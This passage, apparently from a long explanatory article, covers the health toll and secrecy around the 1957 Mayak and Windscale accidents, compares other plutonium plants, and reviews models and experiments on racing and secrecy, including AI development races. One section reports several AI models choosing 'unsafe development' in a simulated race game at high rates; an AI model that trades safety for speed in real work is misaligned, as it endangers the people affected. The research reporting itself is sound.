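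The second analysis was larger and ran for 50 years, to the end of 2006. It covered 21,427 people from 33 villages, some evacuated and some not, and compared cohort members with each other. Their average dose to the stomach, which stands in for most soft organs, was 28 milligrays, and the highest was about 600. There were 1,039 deaths from solid cancer, and the death rate from these cancers rose by 5.7 percent for every 100 milligrays, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 12.5 percent. On this estimate, radiation caused about 26 of the deaths.

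A companion study of 1,426 diagnosed cancers, running to 2009, found a rise of 4.9 percent per 100 milligrays and attributed 27 cases to radiation. The 90 percent confidence interval is 0.3 to 10 percent, and the usual 95 percent interval would probably include zero. Only 6 percent of the cohort received more than 100 milligrays, and the upward slope comes largely from that small group. The evidence for some extra cancers is reasonable, but the figure of 26 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. That figure also leaves out many people, because by the end of 2006, 19 percent of the cohort had moved out of the study area and the researchers did not know what had happened to another 16 percent.

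The risk per unit of dose in this cohort, 57 percent per gray, is close to that of the Japanese bomb survivors, although the villagers received much of their dose slowly. This makes it harder to explain the missing Cumbrian thyroid cancers by arguing that risk estimates are generally too high. But it doesn't settle the dispute over Windscale's 100 deaths, because the Urals result depends on people who received thousands of times the average British dose from the fire.

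The center found no increase in infant deaths. From 1958 to 1989 the rate was 52.4 per thousand among children of people who stayed on contaminated land (42.0 to 64.6) and 57.2 among children of unexposed people (51.7 to 63.1). The exposed families lived where contamination was low, so the result provides little evidence about the villages nearest the plant.

Death rates in Ozyorsk, the present name of Mayak's closed town, show how crude comparisons can hide a risk. Deltour, Tretyakov and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*, compared workers from Mayak's main plants with other residents. In 1998–2010 the death rate among the male workers was 0.77 times that of other male residents (0.73 to 0.81), even though average doses at these plants had been about 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953. The workers' rate was lower because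 employers hire fit people and Mayak's workers lived relatively well. A low death rate across a whole town therefore doesn't prove that radiation did no harm there.

The village cohort also omits the workers and soldiers who cleaned up the plant, where nine tenths of the radioactivity fell, so any estimate of the accident's total effect based only on the villages is incomplete.

### Two hundred deaths and 66 cases of radiation sickness

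Popular accounts often state that at least 200 people died of radiation sickness after the Mayak explosion, usually without citing any names, hospital or study. Numbers of this size go back to hearsay that Medvedev and Tumerman repeated. Doctors who examined the villagers found no acute radiation sickness, which contradicts the figure for the villages. They were Soviet doctors working in secret, but the estimated doses support their findings. Half a sievert lowers blood counts and very rarely kills. Deaths among people on the site are harder to exclude. If the figure refers to later cancers, it is about eight times what the cohort study found.

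The same accounts list 66 cases of chronic radiation syndrome, a diagnosis that Soviet doctors developed for people who received high doses over months or years. Its main sign is impaired blood cell formation, often with nervous and immune disorders. Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, write that A. K. Guskova and G. D. Baysogolov first described it in several hundred Mayak workers. Doctors then diagnosed it in villagers along the Techa in the early 1950s, years before the tank exploded.

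By far the most cases of chronic radiation syndrome were among Mayak workers and residents of the villages along the Techa River. In Mayak's first decade, doctors diagnosed more than 1,800 occupational illnesses caused by radiation, and over 80 percent of them were this syndrome. *Chronic radiation syndrome among residents of the Techa riverside villages* (2012) analyzes 940 cases along the river. The number 66 may be how many river cases remained after a stricter review, since the symptoms overlap with those of many common diseases. The explosion is an unlikely source of these 66 cases, because the people with the highest doses from the plume left within 17 days and doctors found no radiation syndrome among the exposed villagers they examined.

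A third figure, of 49 to 55 cancer deaths, also concerns contamination of the Techa River. Standring and colleagues describe a study that linked about 3 percent of 969 solid cancer deaths and 40 percent of 50 leukemia deaths among the river villagers to radiation, which comes to 29 and 20 deaths, or 49 in all. These deaths are part of the harm that Mayak did, but they would have happened even if the tank had never exploded, because nearly all of the waste entered the river in 1950 and 1951.

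The two exposures are hard to separate completely because some people received both. *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) estimates their number at about 5,000. The Urals center has now merged the river and trace cohorts, which will make small risks easier to detect. But results from the combined group will reflect Mayak's pollution as a whole, so it would be a mistake to quote them as the toll of the 1957 accident.

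### What secrecy did to the evidence

In September 1958, less than a year after the fire, British scientists publicly presented their survey results at a United Nations conference in Geneva (Dunster, Howells and Templeton, *District Surveys following the Windscale Incident, October 1957*, 1958). Others soon published detailed maps of the iodine, which McNally and colleagues were still able to use more than sixty years later. Their main difficulties, neither of them caused by secrecy, were that few children had lived in the contaminated strip and that women who changed their names on marriage were hard to find in old health records.

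In the Urals, the center reached its first general conclusions about the accident in 1975 but could not publish them openly until 1990. Its doctors had worked for years without knowing their patients' doses. At first they had no suitable comparison groups, and the medical records from before the accident were poor. For 27 percent of the cancers in the later study, the only evidence is a death certificate. Some of these problems came from working in a poor rural region with few specialists, which openness would not have changed. But open publication could have brought outside help and criticism while people still remembered where they had lived and what they had eaten.

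Researchers have had to reconstruct the doses. Shishkina and colleagues did so for 48,036 people, using soil measurements, residence histories, diets and strontium measured in people's bodies. To show the uncertainty, they ran the calculation 1,500 times for each person, varying the assumptions. The estimated dose to the bone marrow averaged 0.21 grays. Given the typical spread in the results, a person with that central estimate could have received from about 0.04 to 1.2 grays. A person with a central estimate of 0.03 grays to the stomach could have received from less than 0.01 to about 0.12 grays. Some of these errors affect whole villages, so adding more people to the study does not average them out.

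Foreign scientists gained access to the work in the 1990s. An American military institute published the center's account of the river villagers' illness, *Analysis of Chronic Radiation Sickness Cases in the Population of the Southern Urals* (Kossenko, Akleyev and colleagues, 1994), and the US Department of Energy and the European Commission paid for joint studies. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) reports that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Department of Energy stopped its long-term funding and supported only an orderly close. Many of the program's results were still awaiting publication in December 2025.

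## Comparison with other plants and later accidents

Governments built nearly all the plutonium plants of the 1940s and 1950s in a hurry, so almost any accident at one would have happened at a hurried plant, even if haste made no difference to the risk. Mayak and Windscale present this selection problem because people study them for their accidents. Testing whether haste raised the risk requires the records of other plants.

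### Brookhaven, Belgium and Oak Ridge

The research reactor at Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island in New York, is the closest match to Windscale without the time pressure. It started up in August 1950, two months before Pile No. 1, and also used air to cool aluminum-clad uranium in graphite. No weapons program depended on its output. It ran at about 20 megawatts, a ninth of Windscale's design power, partly because its core was smaller.

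Brookhaven's staff annealed the graphite to reverse its swelling as well as to release stored energy. Schweitzer, Gurinsky and colleagues (1987), in *A Safety Assessment of the Use of Graphite in Nuclear Reactors*, write that the staff first measured how quickly graphite swelled and stored energy at different temperatures. By May 1958 the staff had annealed the reactor seven times without trouble. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advised the US Atomic Energy Commission on safety, agreed in a letter to the commission's chairman, *Brookhaven National Laboratory Research Reactor (BNL)* (1958), that the next anneal posed no serious hazard. The committee cited the earlier anneals, the controls against overheating, an emergency plan, and new fuel made of a uranium alloy that resisted oxidation.

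The advisers had Brookhaven National Laboratory's report *Stored Energy*, which covers the thermocouple pattern, the instruments for detecting failed fuel and a procedure for fighting a graphite fire in a fuel channel. Windscale had too few thermocouples, a scanner that jammed and no plan for a fire in the core. But the report dates from the spring of 1958 and includes an annealing procedure revised that year, so some of these precautions may have been a response to Windscale. Brookhaven loaded its new fuel in January 1957, before the Windscale fire, so most of its seven anneals probably took place with plain uranium in the core.

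Brookhaven's seven anneals without a fire are also too few to show that it was safer. Windscale's two piles had 16 anneals between them, and one ended in a fire. If each Brookhaven anneal had carried the same one-in-16 risk, the chance of seven without a fire would have been (15/16)⁷, or about 64 percent. The same calculation applies to Windscale's Pile No. 2, which had seven anneals without a fire under the same managers and deadlines as Pile No. 1.

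Brookhaven's clearer advantage was time for research. In the lecture *Fundamental Studies of Radiation Damage in Graphite*, Schweitzer (1962) explained that almost everyone else had studied graphite only through its first irradiation and first anneal. His group irradiated and annealed the same samples repeatedly and found that later anneals involved different reactions from the first. This bears on Windscale, where the operators were on their ninth anneal and had found the energy harder to release each time. In *Removal of Radiation Damage from Graphite by Alternate Reirradiations and Low-Temperature Anneals*, Schweitzer and Singer (1964) then showed that repeated anneals could consistently remove the damage, and measurements of the Brookhaven reactor's height agreed. More frequent anneals left less damage, but Windscale had doubled the interval between them. These results came too late for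 Windscale, but a plant short of plutonium had little time for this kind of study.

Brookhaven's researchers also ran about 50 experiments in heated graphite channels ten feet long to find out when graphite burns. Below 650 °C, they could not produce a large temperature rise at any airflow. Somewhat above that, a strong flow cooled the channel, while a weak one could let the graphite burn. Windscale's operators had no such figures when they had to decide whether to run the fans in 1952 and again in 1957, and their channels also contained uranium.

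From this work, Schweitzer and colleagues concluded that stored energy neither started the Windscale fire nor contributed to it, and that the uranium burned after the second heating broke the cans. In his 1962 lecture, Schweitzer had said that many specialists blamed the stored energy. The later conclusion is probably right that the uranium burned first. *Review of Potential Wigner Effect Impacts on the Irradiated Graphite* (Zhou, 2022) gives a burning temperature of about 300 °C for exposed uranium, less than half that of graphite. But the claim that stored energy contributed nothing is too strong. Windscale's anneals released only the energy that comes out at fairly low temperatures, so the rest remained in the graphite and could add heat once the fire reached it.

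The most dangerous part of an anneal was thus heating metal fuel in air, and Belgian engineers avoided it. After their small air-cooled reactor BR1 had run for six years, they unloaded all the uranium and heated the graphite electrically. *Reacteur BR1 première operation de recuit* reports that the graphite stored up to about 90 calories per gram, less than half the energy needed to heat graphite from room temperature to 650 °C. At Windscale, the same method would have required unloading about 70,000 cartridges before each anneal, and the pressure to produce plutonium gave the operators a strong reason to avoid that.

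The air-cooled reactor at Oak Ridge is a less tidy comparison. Its builders were in a great hurry, but they still made time for a slow check that managers thought essential. They started the reactor up in November 1943 as a wartime pilot plant for Hanford. They lacked detailed knowledge, so they made most of its parts stronger than necessary. One loading took about 43,000 fuel slugs, and the physicist Lyle Borst had workers weigh each one before and after ten days of heating, because a gain in weight meant that air was getting through a faulty can.

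The Oak Ridge reactor ran for twenty years at a fiftieth of Windscale's power without a serious accident. After its final shutdown, workers tested a backup system designed to stop the chain reaction by dropping boron-steel balls into the core, but the balls had rusted together and did not fall. The reactor may have run for years without a working backup, and nobody could have known this from its clean record.

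### Hanford and Marcoule

Hanford's builders were racing Germany, and they too had trouble with graphite. During the war, operators kept it well below 200 °C because they feared it would oxidize. This was a mistake, since graphite irradiated at low temperatures swells and stores a great deal of energy. Curtiss (1958), in *Graphite Radiation Damage as a Reactor Operational Problem*, recalls Hanford's reactors "literally bulging at the seams". The swelling lifted the top shields, bent the control-rod channels and made it hard to load fuel.

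Laboratory tests showed that graphite hardly grew when irradiated at 200 to 250 °C. Hanford's staff therefore replaced the helium around the graphite with carbon dioxide, which conducts heat less well. The graphite ran hotter and lost much of its damage during normal operation, so Hanford never had to trigger a release of its stored energy deliberately. The fuel also sat in water-cooled tubes, away from the air, and the water could carry off the heat of an unplanned release. Hanford and Windscale had similar deadlines and gaps in knowledge, but a mistake about graphite at Hanford led to bent tubes instead of a fire. For this type of accident, the choice of coolant probably mattered more than the pace of the work.

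The British engineers who chose air cooling for Windscale had feared a meltdown at a water-cooled reactor. Hanford's water-cooled reactors never had one, and the plant's remote site would have limited the harm if they had.

Hanford, however, did a great deal of harm without a reactor accident. Between 1944 and 1947 its workers dissolved fuel after only a short cooling period to get plutonium sooner. Much of the iodine-131 had not yet decayed, and the plant released around 700,000 curies of it, more than ten times the revised estimate for the Windscale fire. In December 1949 it deliberately released about 8,000 curies more in an experiment intended to help detect Soviet plutonium plants. More than 60 of its older waste tanks are also known or suspected to have leaked. A comparison limited to accidents would leave out the iodine releases, the clearest damage that haste did at Hanford.

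France also had an air-cooled graphite reactor, G1, at Marcoule in the Rhône valley. It was part of the program that led to the first French bomb test in 1960. On 26 October 1956, almost a year before the Windscale fire, operators brought G1 to its full power of 40 megawatts, and radiation monitors soon raised an alarm. The operators looked into the core through optical instruments and saw that the magnesium can of a fuel element had largely burned away. Investigators suspected that the cause was a leaking can, a cartridge sticking out into the air gap in the middle of the core, or an object blocking the channel.

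The fire stayed in one channel, and G1 ran until 1968. France was under some pressure to produce plutonium, but nobody has traced this fire to a hurried decision, and all three suspected causes could occur whether or not the work was rushed. The instruments provide a more useful contrast with Windscale. At Marcoule an alarm sounded soon after the reactor reached full power, whereas the Windscale staff did not see glowing metal until more than two days after the second heating began.

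### Accidents without an arms race

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a commercial power station in Pennsylvania, partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The station had no part in a weapons program.

A closer parallel to Mayak is the explosion at Tomsk-7, a Siberian plant that separated uranium and plutonium from used fuel. On 6 April 1993, after the Cold War had ended, workers added concentrated nitric acid to a tank of uranium solution that still contained some organic solvent, and did not mix the contents properly. The acid and solvent reacted, producing gas that burst the tank and blew out part of the building. The accident is rated level 4 on the event scale, two levels below Mayak.

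The 1993 explosion at Tomsk-7 involved chemistry similar to Mayak's, with solvent in place of acetate. The hazard was already known, because acid and solvent had exploded at American plants in 1953 and 1975. Such an accident can therefore happen without an arms race, and even when operators understand the chemistry, because they may not notice that both substances are in the tank.

### Whether Hanford learned from Mayak

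American reactor engineers quickly learned of the Windscale fire and used what the British had learned, even though Macmillan withheld the Penney Report. British and American specialists met in London in December 1957, where Curtiss presented Hanford's experience. A team from the United States also visited England, investigated the fire and briefed the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards before its letter of 12 May 1958. The committee also had British reports on the March 1958 anneal of a research reactor at Harwell, including a written manual of the kind Windscale had lacked.

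Mayak is a harder test, because Hanford had similar waste and the Soviet government said nothing for almost 32 years. Hanford's 177 underground tanks hold more than 55 million gallons of this waste. In the mid-1950s, workers added ferrocyanide to make cesium settle out of the liquid so that they could make room in the tanks. Ferrocyanide can burn with nitrate, as the acetate did at Mayak, if the mixture is hot and dry enough. Some tanks also built up hydrogen and other flammable gases and released them in bursts.

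Congress acted soon after the Soviet acknowledgment of June 1989:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1989 | A newspaper article uses Kyshtym to warn about waste at the two American plutonium plants |
| June 1990 | An American delegation, including Donald Wodrich of Hanford's operating company, visits Mayak |
| September 1990 | Hanford starts a waste tank safety program |
| October 1990 | The Energy Department formally declares that its safety analysis does not cover ferrocyanide adequately |
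| 31 October 1990 | Wodrich briefs a federal safety committee on the Mayak explosion |
| 5 November 1990 | The law on Hanford's tanks takes effect |

The law required the energy secretary to identify every tank with a serious potential for a release, and these tanks became known as the watch list. *Safety measures for waste tanks at Hanford Nuclear Reservation* also required the department to install any missing monitoring, if it could do so safely, and write emergency plans by March 1991. The department had to stop adding high-level waste to the listed tanks unless it had no safer alternative or found that a tank posed no serious risk. In 1996 the list had 54 tanks, almost a third of Hanford's total.

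News of Mayak influenced the debate. The Los Angeles Times' *Fiddling as Nuclear Disaster Brews* (1989) opened with the Soviet explosion before turning to the American tanks. Senator John Glenn, who chaired a hearing on Hanford in 1990, warned of an explosion on the scale of Kyshtym. Cochran and colleagues record Wodrich's visit and briefing, which show that Hanford's own managers were studying the accident.

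The Energy Department already knew of the hazard when the Soviet Union acknowledged the Mayak explosion in 1989. It had considered a ferrocyanide explosion in a 1987 environmental impact statement. The bursts of flammable gas were a separate problem that Hanford staff could observe directly. Chernobyl and the end of the Cold War had also brought more scrutiny to American weapons plants. Most likely, news of Mayak led Congress to take seriously a danger that had been a calculation in a long document, and so hastened measures that Hanford needed anyway.

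Soviet secrecy and American officials both contributed to the delay. An honest Soviet account in 1958 would have come too late to keep most of the ferrocyanide out of Hanford's tanks, but Hanford could have started monitoring them decades sooner. In 1978 the Energy Department dismissed the idea of a waste explosion. It could have checked its tanks when Oak Ridge published its findings a year later, although Soviet silence made the evidence easier to dismiss.

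The tanks turned out to be less dangerous than Congress feared. According to the Department of Energy, the hottest of the older ferrocyanide tanks was below 60 °C, while the reaction became a concern at about 190 °C. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, reports that later studies judged an explosion improbable because a little water prevents the reaction and ferrocyanide breaks down into less energetic substances as it ages. This breakdown suggests that the risk was greater in the early years, when the waste was fresh and hot and Hanford knew least about it. Secrecy about Mayak therefore left Hanford with a risk it did not examine properly for decades, but there is no evidence that it led to an explosion there.

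### What the cases can support

The ratings of hurry and secrecy in this table are rough judgments about the period when each plant was built or the accident happened.

| Plant | Hurry | Secrecy | Hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak waste store | High | Very high | Self-heating waste with nitrate and acetate | Tank exploded in 1957 |
| Windscale Pile No. 1 | High | High | Uranium and graphite in air | Fire during the ninth anneal |
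| Windscale Pile No. 2 | High | High | Uranium and graphite in air | Seven anneals without a fire |
| Oak Ridge reactor | High until 1945, then low | High until 1945, then lower | Uranium and graphite in air, at low power | No serious accident in 20 years |
| Brookhaven reactor | Low | Low | Uranium and graphite in air, at low power | Seven anneals without a fire by May 1958 |
| Marcoule G1 | Moderate | Moderate | Uranium and graphite in air | Fire in one channel in 1956 |
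| Hanford reactors | High | High | Uranium and graphite, cooled by water | Swollen graphite, no fire |
| Hanford separation plants and tanks | High | High | Fresh fuel and self-heating waste | Large iodine releases and leaks, no tank explosion |
| Three Mile Island | No arms race | Low | Power reactor | Partial meltdown in 1979 |
| Tomsk-7 | Low | Moderate | Nitric acid and solvent | Tank burst in 1993 |

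Haste does not always lead to disaster, since Pile No. 2 and Hanford's reactors escaped one, and disasters also happen without an arms race. It is still reasonable to think that haste makes accidents more likely, just as speeding makes a crash more likely even though most speeding drivers arrive safely.

Ten cases are too few to measure the effect of haste on accident risk. If haste doubled a plant's lifetime risk of a serious accident from 10 to 20 percent, a study would need about 200 hurried plants and 200 unhurried ones to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and the world has never had that many plutonium plants. Haste also tended to come with other risks, since the hurried plants were usually large producers. Brookhaven, for example, differed from Windscale in its power as well as its deadlines.

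The two Windscale piles make the most informative comparison because they had so much in common. The main known difference was that Pile No. 1 had more stored energy to release, which points to the longer interval between anneals as a cause of the fire. Haste may well have contributed by giving the managers a reason to keep the pile running, but this comparison cannot show that it did, because both piles were run in equal haste.

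Secrecy also distorts the table, which can include only accidents that became public. A table drawn up in 1975 would have left out the Mayak explosion, and serious accidents at other secret plants may still be missing.

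## Theories, models and experiments on racing and secrecy

When records from real plants contain too little evidence to measure the effect of haste, theorists can describe a race in a few equations, change one condition at a time and calculate how much risk sensible competitors would accept. They can use such a model to check whether an argument about racing or secrecy is logically consistent and to find which facts it depends on, but they can't use it to show that haste caused either accident.

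### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled teams competing to build the first powerful AI, though they meant the model to cover other technology races too. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses how much safety to keep. Safety slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding disaster.

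| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ |
| µ | The top of that range; when it is high, skill matters more than cutting corners |
| s | The safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk) |
| c − s | A team's score; the highest score wins |
| 1 − s | The chance of disaster, using the winner's s |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a rival's success is as good as one's own) to 1 (it is as bad as a disaster) |
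| Δ | The leader's advantage in capability over the next team |

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s. If the laggard accepts second place, the leader succeeds with probability s, so the laggard can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, the laggard has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins and succeeds with about that probability, so it can expect almost s − Δ. Overtaking pays when

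s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

A leader that chooses a safety level above Δ/e will therefore lose the race. A level below Δ/e would add risk for no benefit, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and four races in five end in disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5, and half of the races end in disaster, even though neither team wants one and both know the odds. The laggard's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it stays behind (0.5 × 0.6) or overtakes (0.5 − 0.2). Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also worked out the laggard's own safety, which is 0.3 in this example. This keeps the leader at 0.5, because it would lose the race if it raised its safety to 0.6.

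### Why knowing a rival's strength can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which teams know different amounts about capability. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 82% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 73% |

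In the middle column, the race surprisingly gets more dangerous as the teams learn more. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak, so a dangerous winner emerges only if both teams are weak. When the teams know each other's capabilities, two strong teams will also cut safety if their capabilities are close. When µ is large, doubling it cuts the chance that both teams are weak to a quarter of its previous value, but cuts the chance that they are close only to about half.

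A team working in secret still knows its own capability, so the case for secrecy depends on comparing the last two rows. Their order reverses in the right-hand column, where enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more than skill. Even in this model, then, hiding one's capability from a rival reduces the danger only under some conditions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues narrowed those conditions further by adding luck. In their version, the team with the higher score usually wins but can lose:

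chance that team 1 wins = exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

Here k is a team's score, c − s, and m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows it approaches the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues. A team with a 0.2 lead in score wins 73 percent of the time at m = 5 and 98 percent at m = 20. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9, open knowledge is safer than secrecy until m reaches about 6, at which point the same lead gives a 77 percent chance of winning. Secrecy is safer in more decisive races because a close rival then gives the leader a strong reason to cut safety.

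The paper uses the missile race of the late 1950s to illustrate how secrecy can do harm. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, so the United States built quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, while it had 40 itself. This is a good example of a country that led a race but believed it was behind. However, the paper offers only one historical case for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, and cases picked to illustrate a model are weak evidence for it.

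### Races in which competitors can respond

In the models described so far, each team chooses its level of safety once. Real competitors watch each other and adjust, so information has another use. A firm can slow down if it can see that its rival has done so too.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance until they decide to stop for good. The leader's advances expose both to a disaster that would end their profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival were standing still. If the news arrives slowly enough, there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But when the firms have only moderate trust in each other's good sense, somewhat faster detection can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have been possible, because it can tempt each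 firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Much faster detection makes the early stop possible again.

In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of it. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race, safety research moves at 60 percent of racing speed, and the risk is the same however far ahead of safety the firms are. Keeping pace with safety research would cut profit growth by 4 percentage points, so both firms would gain by doing so if racing carried more than a 4 percent annual risk of disaster. They might still race, because one firm could gain by pulling ahead alone. Mutual restraint also becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm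 that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

These results count against reading the earlier model as advice to hide one's strength. Knowing a rival's position can provoke a team that chooses only once to race harder, but firms that interact repeatedly need that knowledge to hold each other to a slower pace.

Among other recent models, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) compares a complete pause with a race that carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to choose the pause. The results depend heavily on the value placed on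 winning, which nobody can measure in advance.

### Hiding capability and hiding hazards

In these models, competitors may not know each other's strength, but they always know exactly how dangerous their own choices are. Concealing an accident takes away knowledge of the danger, so the models do not justify the Soviet government's secrecy after the Mayak explosion.

In the pacing example, suppose racing really carries a 6 percent annual risk, but the firms have not heard of an earlier accident and believe the risk is 2 percent. They will see no reason to slow down, although both would gain from doing so because the true risk is above the 4 percent threshold. In a related result, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the more harm a disaster would do to the competitors, the safer the race becomes, or at least it gets no more dangerous, whatever they know about each other's capability. News that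 makes an accident look worse should therefore help even where news about a rival's strength would do harm.

Concealment probably also slows safety research, because engineers learn partly from other people's accidents, as Hanford's engineers eventually did from Mayak's. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this effect because it sets the speed of safety research in advance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the same simplification among its limitations.

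But an accident report can contain both kinds of information. A full account of the Mayak tank would have warned Hanford, but its list of isotopes would also have helped American analysts estimate how much fuel the plant had processed. AI raises a similar problem. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on government AI safety institutes, points out that a method for testing whether a model has a dangerous ability can also help someone bring out that ability. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that joint safety research may advance capabilities as a side effect.

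RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that rivals avoid technical cooperation and instead share risk-management procedures and incident reports. This approach would have worked fairly well in 1957. A Soviet warning against letting nitrate and acetate dry out in a hot tank would have revealed something about Soviet chemistry but very little about the number of Soviet bombs. Governments under race pressure may refuse to share even that much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that an AI race will encourage secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder.

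### Experiments with people and AI models

Very few experiments have put people in a race of this kind. The most direct is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which paired people online as rival companies. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players shared them if tied.

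A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a 90 percent maximum, two players who are always safe in an average race of nine rounds can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect about 7. But a player who takes one unsafe round against a safe opponent wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of losing it, and can expect about 99 points. Each player therefore has a strong incentive to choose unsafe development, even though both do badly if they keep choosing it.

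Neither of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered came true. Players with a maximum risk of 90 percent played no more safely than those at 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The 10 percent group did behave differently. According to one caption, they chose unsafe development less often than the others, but the test statistics and regressions indicate that they chose it more often, which is also more plausible.

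The clearest pattern, which came from analyses planned afterward, was that the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, being behind was associated with more unsafe play, but this association barely reached statistical significance in one analysis and missed it in another. After a player's own unsafe choice, being behind tended to go with less unsafe play.

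Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven AI models, with 60 plays for each. These are the shares of unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

The models differed far more from one another than a general theory of racing would suggest, and each varied less from game to game than people did. It is also unclear how well they understood the game. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Renaming the two choices with neutral letters also changed its play. The figures come from particular models given particular instructions, so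 they are weak evidence of how an AI system would act if it were helping to run a laboratory.

Neither experiment tests the central claims about haste and secrecy. Every player had a rival, so there was no comparison group without one. The human players could always see their opponent's progress and last choice, so nobody has yet tested in this game whether hiding this information makes a race safer. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the fallout of 1957 also affected other people. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a role-playing game, Intelligence Rising, that researchers have used to explore richer situations, but its players can do almost anything and it has no controlled comparison.

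### How well the race models fit 1957

The assumption that safety slows work down fits some decisions at Windscale but fits others badly. The thicker tritium rods and the longer interval between anneals both increased production but reduced safety. Delaying the second heating, however, would have lost almost no time, and the engineers who chose air cooling thought it both safer and quicker to build.

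The models also assume that competitors know their own risks. This was false at both plants, because Windscale's thermocouples were misplaced and Mayak's calculation was mistaken. A program that misjudges its risk can have an accident even without a rival. Race pressure may still have mattered by leaving less time to check the instruments and the calculation, but no race model described here includes the time and effort needed to find out how dangerous something is.

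The arms race in 1957 also differed from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the first success ends the race. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had had the bomb for years, and Mayak was competing over the size of a stockpile, where each extra kilogram of plutonium added a little and no single day decided the outcome. That should have made large risks less attractive. But the model's teams suffer fully from any disaster they cause, while the people who set production targets did not live in the villages downwind. This second difference encouraged risk-taking and was probably more important.

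Britain fits the models least well, because it was trying to impress an ally as much as to deter an enemy. Emery-Xu and colleagues remark that the United States would presumably have taken fewer risks in the war if its rival for the bomb had been Britain instead of Germany. By the same reasoning, Britain should have been cautious after the war, because there was little enmity between the two allies. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) also conclude in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard facing a moderately hostile leader holds off using a risky technology until it has caught up. Britain was far behind a friendly leader and ran its piles anyway. Its ministers wanted the standing that came with having the bomb, which they could gain without catching up.

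Britain's hydrogen-bomb deadline needs a different model, in which a fixed date replaces the rival. A program with 0.2 of capability to spare can then keep a safety of 0.2 and still finish in time. This resembles the result of the two-team race at full enmity, but a date does not respond to what the program does, so there is no spiral in which each side cuts safety because the other has. A firm promise that it could test later, or American help with the bomb, would have helped Britain slow down, but learning more about Soviet or American capability would not have.

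*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyzes an arrangement in which a leader shares some discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue a particular technology. The McMahon Act did nearly the reverse, cutting off sharing without requiring any restraint.

### Perrow, Sagan and the failure to learn

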